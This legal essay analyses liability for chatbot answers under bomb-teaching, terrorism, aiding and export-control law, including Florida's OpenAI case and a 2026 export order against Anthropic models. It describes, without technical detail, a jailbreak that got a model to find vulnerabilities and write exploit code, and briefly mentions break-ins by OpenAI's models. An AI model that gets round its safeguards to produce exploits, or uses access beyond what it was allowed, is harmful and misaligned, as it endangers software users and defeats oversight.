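Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, a recipe for a similar bomb was on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching bomb-making, but Congress did not pass one until 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the delay. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers legitimately teach people to make and use their products, and legal commentators doubted that the ban was constitutional. Negotiators from the two chambers removed it from one anti-terrorism bill and two defence bills. It passed as part of a private bill for the relief of Kerr-McGee and other named companies.

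Congress required proof of intent or knowledge mainly to keep the ban within the First Amendment. In 1997 the Justice Department reported that anyone could find detailed weapon instructions in reference books, in the underground press and on the internet. It warned that the government can seldom punish people for sharing true information they obtained lawfully, even if the information is dangerous. The government has much more freedom to punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as advice to an accomplice. Feinstein's draft already required that the teacher intend or know that someone would use the information for a crime. The department recommended tightening the knowledge requirement, so that the teacher must know that a particular recipient intends to use the information for a crime, and Congress agreed.

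The resulting law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), contains two offences. Both cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing such information "by any means". Weapons of mass destruction include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Subparagraph (A) requires the teacher to intend that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. Someone who posts a manual hoping that a stranger will use it for such a crime commits this offence even if they never learn who reads it. Subparagraph (B) requires the teacher to know that the recipient intends such a crime. A teacher who knows this is guilty even if they only want the fee or disapprove of the plan.

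Either offence can be committed without anyone building the weapon. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and the maximum fine is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Companies can be charged because "person" in American statutes includes them. The law doesn't cover cyberattacks or most guns. Its reach shrank in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the looser half of the definition of a crime of violence as too vague. The remaining half covers only crimes that have the use, attempted use or threat of physical force as an element.

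### United States v. Arthur

In *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025), the Fourth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether subparagraph (B) is constitutional. Prosecutors had barely used the provision in the previous 26 years. Arthur ran Tackleberry Solutions, which sold manuals and training for fighting a tyrannical government. After a fatal incident involving one of his customers in June 2020, FBI agents searched the customer's home and found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described.

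The FBI then sent an informant, known as Buckshot, to ask Arthur for training. Buckshot said he wanted to be ready because agents of the ATF, the federal bureau that polices firearms and explosives, had been to his house and would probably come back. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house with explosives, and charged him for it. A jury convicted Arthur on nine counts, eight of them for the bombs and illegal firearms that agents found at his own house. The judge sentenced him to 25 years, including 20 for the teaching, the maximum for that count.

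On appeal, Arthur's lawyers argued that (B) criminalised so much protected speech that the court should strike it down for everyone. They didn't claim that he had a right to teach Buckshot. They said that aiding, conspiracy and similar crimes require the speaker to want the crime to happen, whereas (B) requires only knowledge, which prosecutors can easily prove. A physics teacher might avoid the subject of explosions for fear of a violent student, though Arthur's lawyer conceded at the hearing that examples like this were unpersuasive. He gave other examples in which someone publishes bomb-making information widely, later learns that a reader is planning an attack, and has to either withdraw it or risk prison.

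The court upheld the law by two votes to one. Judge Agee reasoned that someone who explains bomb-making to a person he knows is planning a bombing has helped with the crime, much as if he had handed over the explosives, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. The publisher isn't liable, because the law requires a teacher to know of the planned crime at the time of the teaching. In Agee's example, a man who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and learns afterwards that one of them plans to use it hasn't broken the law. Agee also suggested, without deciding, that (B) covers information directed at specified people and (A) covers material distributed to the general public.

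Agee wrote that Buckshot couldn't have committed his crime without Arthur's instruction. That is doubtful, because the Justice Department had found that anyone could easily get such instructions. But the comparison with handing over explosives doesn't depend on that claim, since a person who supplies a murderer is guilty even if the murderer could have bought the same thing elsewhere.

Judge Gregory, dissenting, objected that the offence depends on what the listener intends, which a speaker can't be sure of, so a prudent speaker will say less. He noted that the law covers information that pertains even "in part" to an explosive, and that the same court had once held that gasoline is an explosive. He added that knowledge is easy to prove, because courts let juries infer it from deliberate ignorance, as with a pharmacist who buys suspiciously cheap medicine.

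Buckshot was working for the FBI and presumably didn't intend to kill anyone, so it is hard to see how Arthur could have known of such an intent. Arthur didn't raise this point on appeal, neither judge discussed it, and the decision leaves open whether a sting can prove this offence.

### Section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act

Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence by collecting or recording information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or by possessing a document that contains it, even if they have no violent purpose. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such a document over the internet, which covers people who read or stream material without saving it. Parliament also raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen.

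The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out what prosecutors must prove under section 58 in *R v G* (2009). The defendant must have had control of the document, known that he had it, and known what kind of information it contained. The information must be of practical help to terrorists in particular, which covers a bomb manual but not a train timetable. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant had any connection with terrorism. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, pleaded guilty under section 58 to having an al-Qaeda training manual, although the police never classed the murders as terrorism.

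A defendant with a reasonable excuse is not guilty. Once he produces some evidence of one, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. The 2019 list also covers a defendant who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information. Other excuses have to be objectively reasonable. A defendant called G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected bomb-making material to annoy the prison staff, and the House of Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse.

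The offence probably covers a person who gets instructions from a chatbot. Someone who asks for a bomb recipe and reads the answer has viewed it over the internet, and may also have made a record by prompting the model to write it. Anyone who saves the answer possesses it, even if the model runs offline on a laptop. The Act counts electronic records, and chat services normally store conversations, which weakens a defendant's argument that text generated on request isn't a document. If the model refuses, prosecutors might still charge the user with an attempt.

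Someone who asks an innocent chemistry question and gets a dangerous answer can say he had no reason to expect it. That defence weakens if he reads the text and keeps it. People who test models for dangerous answers also need a reasonable excuse, and the research exception covers a university team more clearly than a company's testers.

### When a chatbot gives the lesson

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to blow up a federal building, and the chatbot explains how to make the bomb. He hasn't broken 842(p), which punishes only people who pass information on. He may be guilty of attempting the bombing once he takes a substantial step towards it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, says the AI's help doesn't affect his own guilt. In Britain he would probably be guilty under section 58 as soon as he read the answer.

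The chatbot did much the same as Arthur, but it can't commit the offence because it isn't an individual or a legal entity. The company that runs it can commit the offence, and it probably does distribute the information, but it doesn't want anyone to bomb a building, which rules out (A). Subparagraph (B) requires the company to know what this user intends. No employee read his words before the answer went out, so the company didn't know, unless a court takes the new step of treating the system's processing of those words as the company's knowledge.

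The timing rule in *Arthur* protects the company if a reviewer reads the conversation the next day, because the teaching is already over, as it was for the man who sent out the book. But if the reviewer leaves the account open and the chatbot answers a follow-up question, the company is then teaching someone whose plan one of its employees has read.

A company that monitors its users therefore faces a greater risk of liability under (B) than one that doesn't. The rule on deliberate ignorance reduces the advantage of not monitoring, but it applies only to someone who strongly suspects a particular fact and avoids confirming it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them are planning violence without suspecting any particular user. The developer of an open-weight model faces even less risk, because it never sees the conversations. It would be liable only if it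 released the model hoping that someone would use it for an attack, and if a court accepted that the weights are information about weapons.

### Recklessness, aiding and corporate knowledge

Some offences don't require proof that the defendant knew the instructions would be misused. As the Fourth Circuit noted, another American law on teaching the use of firearms and explosives, 18 U.S.C. 231, applies to a teacher who had "reason to know" how the pupil would use the lesson, but it covers only use in a civil disorder. The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 punishes reckless as well as intentional distribution of terrorist publications. Instructions count as a terrorist publication only if some readers are likely to understand that their main purpose is to help terrorists, which is hard to show for an answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

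If someone dies, prosecutors can also use the general law on reckless killing, which covers people who consciously ignore a serious risk without wishing anyone harm. Just Security reviews the precedents. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging Uber.

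In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or animals or got out of control. The state's supreme court later held that murder in such a case requires the defendant to be aware of endangering human life. An AI company would come close to her position if it had received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping with specific, imminent attacks and had chosen not to add a well-known safeguard. Even then, the case would differ from Knoller's because the death would also depend on the user's decision to kill.

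Aiding is the more natural charge when a user has committed a crime, but American law generally requires that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more, under a law that requires similar intent. Prosecutors said FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as every other customer. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court likewise held that a platform doesn't aid terrorists merely by knowing that they use it.

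A general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx, except that it can tailor its help to each user. Just Security argues that a jury will infer intent more readily when the help is more detailed and targeted, and a chatbot can fit its advice to a user's budget and equipment at least as closely as Backpage's staff did for advertisers. But those staff chose to help, while nobody at an AI company chose to answer this user. Publishers have usually avoided liability for a similar reason. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit did let relatives of murder victims proceed with a suit against Paladin Press over a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of argument that it intended to help murderers, a concession an AI company is unlikely to make.

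Prosecutors might instead try to prove what the company knew by combining what its employees knew. Since 1909 American law has held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also add together what different employees know, as a federal appeals court did in 1987 in a case against the Bank of New England. That could help prosecutors if one employee had read a user's threats and another knew that the model was still answering him. Internal safety warnings are usually more general. A memo reporting that the model sometimes explains explosives is good evidence that the company was aware of a risk, and so of recklessness, but even many such memos wouldn't prove that the company knew of a particular user's plan.

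South Korean law requires less to convict an accessory. Article 32 of the Criminal Act punishes anyone who helps with another person's crime, though less severely than the main offender. The helper need only have foreseen that the crime might happen and accepted that possibility. In 2007 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the operators of Soribada, a file-sharing service, and held that they didn't need to know who was infringing copyright, or when or where. By that reasoning, managers who knew and accepted that some users were getting help with attacks could have the necessary intent without knowing anything about a particular user.

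The Korean court also limited the offence in a 2021 case about links to pirated videos, requiring that the help make a real contribution to the crime, for instance by raising its chance of success. For a chatbot, that would come close to requiring proof of uplift. The Criminal Act applies only to human beings unless a specific statute extends the penalty to their employer, so prosecutors would have to charge a manager or an engineer.

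### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is testing the aiding theory in the case of a shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded several others on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, is due to stand trial on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says Ikner asked ChatGPT what gun to use, what ammunition it took and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that the chat records also include a question about how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention.

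Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites a state law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." But ChatGPT isn't a person, and Florida's standard jury instruction on aiding requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. Federal prosecutors couldn't easily use 842(p) either, because it doesn't cover ordinary guns. A gun shop or a fellow student could have given Ikner much of the information he allegedly asked for.

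The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for employees who knew something. The subpoenas demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, organisational charts, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if an employee had read Ikner's messages before the shooting. OpenAI told WPTV that after learning of the attack, it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy and denied that the company was responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors have not announced any charges against OpenAI. In October, Ikner's lawyers asked for the evidence from the investigation, including anything that might help show he is not guilty or reduce his sentence.

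The state's civil suit doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have known about Ikner. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* counts ten claims, including negligence and gross negligence. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Proof of that would help Florida show negligence, though the warnings would do little to prove aiding.

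In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that besides dangerous answers, the motion cites children's privacy and break-ins by OpenAI's models, including the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, lists the suit as under deliberation.

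Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, over its safety marketing and the risks to children and other vulnerable users, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. Survivors and victims' families have sued in federal court in Florida, where OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions of those suits too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

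Uthmeier may doubt that existing criminal law is enough. In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes the target as AI products that "aid or abet crimes". Prosecutors will face the same gap as before if the new offence requires the company to know what a user is planning, but omitting that requirement will invite the free-speech objections that led Congress to put a mental element into 842(p).

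## Requiring an export licence for AI models and their answers

American export law can penalise an AI company for an answer that no employee read and that the company never meant its model to give. The law treats some technical information like physical goods, so anyone who gives a foreigner access to it may need a government licence first. Until 2026, officials applied export law to AI mainly by restricting chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone.

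### How export law covers information

The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The ITAR also control "technical data", meaning information necessary to design, develop, produce or operate a military item. The EAR also control "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a dual-use item on their lists. As Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out, neither definition depends on who produced the information. A design for a missile guidance system is therefore technical data whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it.

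Information can count as exported without leaving the country. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. ITAR works the same way, and JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists examples such as giving a foreign engineer access to a code repository or discussing a system's design with one on a video call. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, so export law doesn't stop a chatbot from explaining a weapon to an American who wants to use it at home.

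Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, because restricting it would be futile and would hinder research. The EAR exclusion covers anything the public can obtain and freely pass on, including material on open websites. The ITAR exclusion covers only information released through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. A document on a website may therefore be exempt from the EAR but controlled under ITAR. Export law is much narrower in this respect than the Atomic Energy Act, which keeps information secret even after it leaks. Much of the chemistry and biology that a model can provide comes from published sources, and repeating it to a foreigner requires no licence.

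Where export law applies, it is stricter about fault than 842(p), the criminal law on teaching bomb-making. Civil violations carry strict liability, which means the government doesn't have to prove intent or knowledge. An AI company that could defeat an 842(p) charge by showing that nobody knew what the user was planning could not use that defence against a civil export violation.

### A single answer as an export

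In the Just Security article, the Law Reform Institute describes its own test of whether chatbots already give out controlled information. It worked with an expert who used to assess for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of the US Munitions List, which sets out the items that ITAR controls. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

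The institute calls this a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were right. The institute also hasn't named the Munitions List categories involved, for fear of helping people get around the rules, and this makes the result hard to interpret because the list runs from firearms to spacecraft. A controlled answer doesn't necessarily provide uplift either, since the legal test is what the information is needed for, and a foreign army might already have it.

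If a user in China gets such an answer, somebody has exported it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to determine and control the sending of the item abroad. The user can't be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. The institute concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model, runs it and gave the user access. It argues that the company has control, though imperfect, because it decides whom to admit and which safeguards to install. This is its response to the objection that nobody at the company decided to send this particular answer, which is Salib's reason for thinking that a chatbot's answers aren't the developer's speech. Because liability is strict, the company isn't automatically excused if a user tricks the model with a jailbreak.

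The argument gets weaker when more than one party has control. If a second firm builds its own product on the model, either firm might be the exporter. If someone abroad runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the answer does not cross a border, and the institute leaves that case aside.

A company's best defence is the exclusion for published information, but the institute gives three reasons why it won't always work: a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains, some of its training text may never have been public in the ways ITAR requires, and a reply to one user isn't a publication. The first reason raises the question that Judge Warren didn't have to decide in the *Progressive* case, whether a text can be restricted when every fact in it is public. A company would face little risk if it could produce a single public document containing the whole answer,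 but chatbot answers rarely come from one document.

Even a company determined to comply can't check every answer as it goes out. Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take a specialist hours, and the specialist has to know who will receive it. In the institute's example, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, and its users can lie about their nationality and hide their location. Checking passports would establish who the recipient is, but the company would still have to determine whether the answer is controlled and whether someone has already published it.

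If the company refused whole subjects instead, the model would become useless to many engineers and students who are entitled to an answer, because the two control lists cover so much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. Otherwise it has to run the service and risk breaking the law. When the institute wrote, neither agency had issued guidance on the problem. The institute wants the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider what foreign models can already do. The EAR already let BIS relax a control when comparable items are available from other countries, a principle called foreign availability. But officials apply it one item at a time, which suits a machine tool better than a model that can write about thousands of controlled items.

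The problem is easier to manage inside an AI company, because an employer knows the nationality of its staff. Foreign employees often work with unreleased models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, and any controlled answer they get could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors manage similar risks with technology control plans, which combine access restrictions, logging, training and audits. The institute recommends that AI companies adopt such plans too.

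### From model weights to a running model

BIS first tried to control AI models through their weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of the most advanced models and required a licence to export them to any destination. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that BIS thought no model had yet reached. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open-weight model, since restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one.

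The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS didn't formally remove the weights category until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, though unenforced. Even if enforced, it wouldn't have applied to users of a hosted model.

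The administration also seemed to have decided against licensing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They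 got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg News, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

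Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS can send one without publishing a draft or inviting comments, and has often done so to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

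On the Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

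Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under export control. Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials trusted the organisations on the list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

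On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* lists the conditions for its return. Anthropic has to report malicious use, look for weaknesses in its own security and work with officials on later releases. Anthropic gives more detail, saying it will give designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It says that some of this continues work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

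### The dispute over the jailbreak

In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. He didn't explain what had created the risk. An administration official told Axios that another company had reported a jailbreak and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The official said the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

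David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who spoke of the company's "recklessness". A single source also reported that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said that officials never raised this with the company, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026).

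Banning foreign users is an odd response to a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak works for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have left the jailbroken model available to American citizens in the United States. The jailbreak became unusable only because the company had to shut the model down for everyone. A nationality rule makes more sense against a foreign intelligence service, and makes the most sense if officials feared that the model would be copied.

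Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that if recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would halt new releases by every developer. After two more weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

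The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Its first statement also didn't mention the exploit code. Still, the security experts who signed the open letter sided with the company, and if the tests are right, this jailbreak provided almost no uplift.

But even if the government didn't believe that this one jailbreak was dangerous, it could take it as a sign that others would follow. Only the safeguards kept the public from a model that Anthropic itself considered too capable to release without them. Anthropic had conceded that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Its evidence that the safeguards were good enough was that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company,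 quoted by Freifeld, said the government had approved the release.

Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this explanation, although OpenAI accepted them at the government's request and never received an order like Anthropic's.

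Anthropic complained that this order came without published standards, written evidence or a fair procedure, but it didn't object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let officials block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order was lawful only if letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the government might consider the export to be the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

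Model weights are the easiest case for export control, because whoever has them has the technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

Access is much harder to treat as a deemed export, because the regulations require a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's explanation of a 2016 rule. BIS said that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either, because the person hasn't learned the underlying technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, the design or the source code.

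BIS had said much the same about cloud computing, in which customers rent the use of someone else's machines. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests most members thought BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The bill had not become law by November.

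The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, access might amount to a release. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Fear of distillation would also justify a limit on bulk questioning more easily than a ban on a Canadian lawyer asking one question.

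Treating the answers as the export avoids the problem of release, since the user receives each answer. This is the Law Reform Institute's theory, and it fits the regulations best. But the government would have to say which controlled items the answers help people develop or use, and Lutnick named only the two models. He would also have to justify banning all answers on the ground that some might be controlled. Rozenshtein thinks that would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

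One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for that concern, but they know of no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners. The government could argue that a ban limited to the listed countries could be evaded, because a Chinese agent can easily open an account in Canada. But the agent can open one in the United States almost as easily, and the provision doesn't authorise a ban on Americans.

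The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before it identifies such a technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. He said that "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications. His answer explains the form of the letter, but not how the models qualified as an emerging technology.

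Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for published material, which extends to widely distributed software. This argument is plausible, according to Harvard Law Review. However, Anthropic had let many people use Fable 5 without distributing the software itself. If a court regarded the answers as speech, the order would also have been a very broad prior restraint.

No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, some of whose developers are Canadians working from Canada, argued among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. It called the loss of Fable 5 an "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped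 the case after the models came back, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave up its restriction before a higher court could rule on it, and the government can use the same legal argument again.

BIS has since claimed more power over remote access to chips, though not to models. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. The rule also applies when a data centre uses that capacity to train models for such companies or supply models to them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's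 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR at all. The rule still has a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic letter, at least where a physical chip crosses a border. But it depends on the amount of computing power, so it doesn't cover a foreigner who asks a hosted model one dangerous question.

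### What the order achieved

Within eighteen days of the order, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Sacks is right that the company had refused to act when asked, the order is probably why it built the classifier. But the classifier may not have removed much danger, since according to Anthropic's figures an attacker could get the same help from Haiku 4.5.

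The effect on other developers may last longer. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that declines to show the government its model before release therefore risks losing its foreign customers, under a legal theory that no judge has examined.

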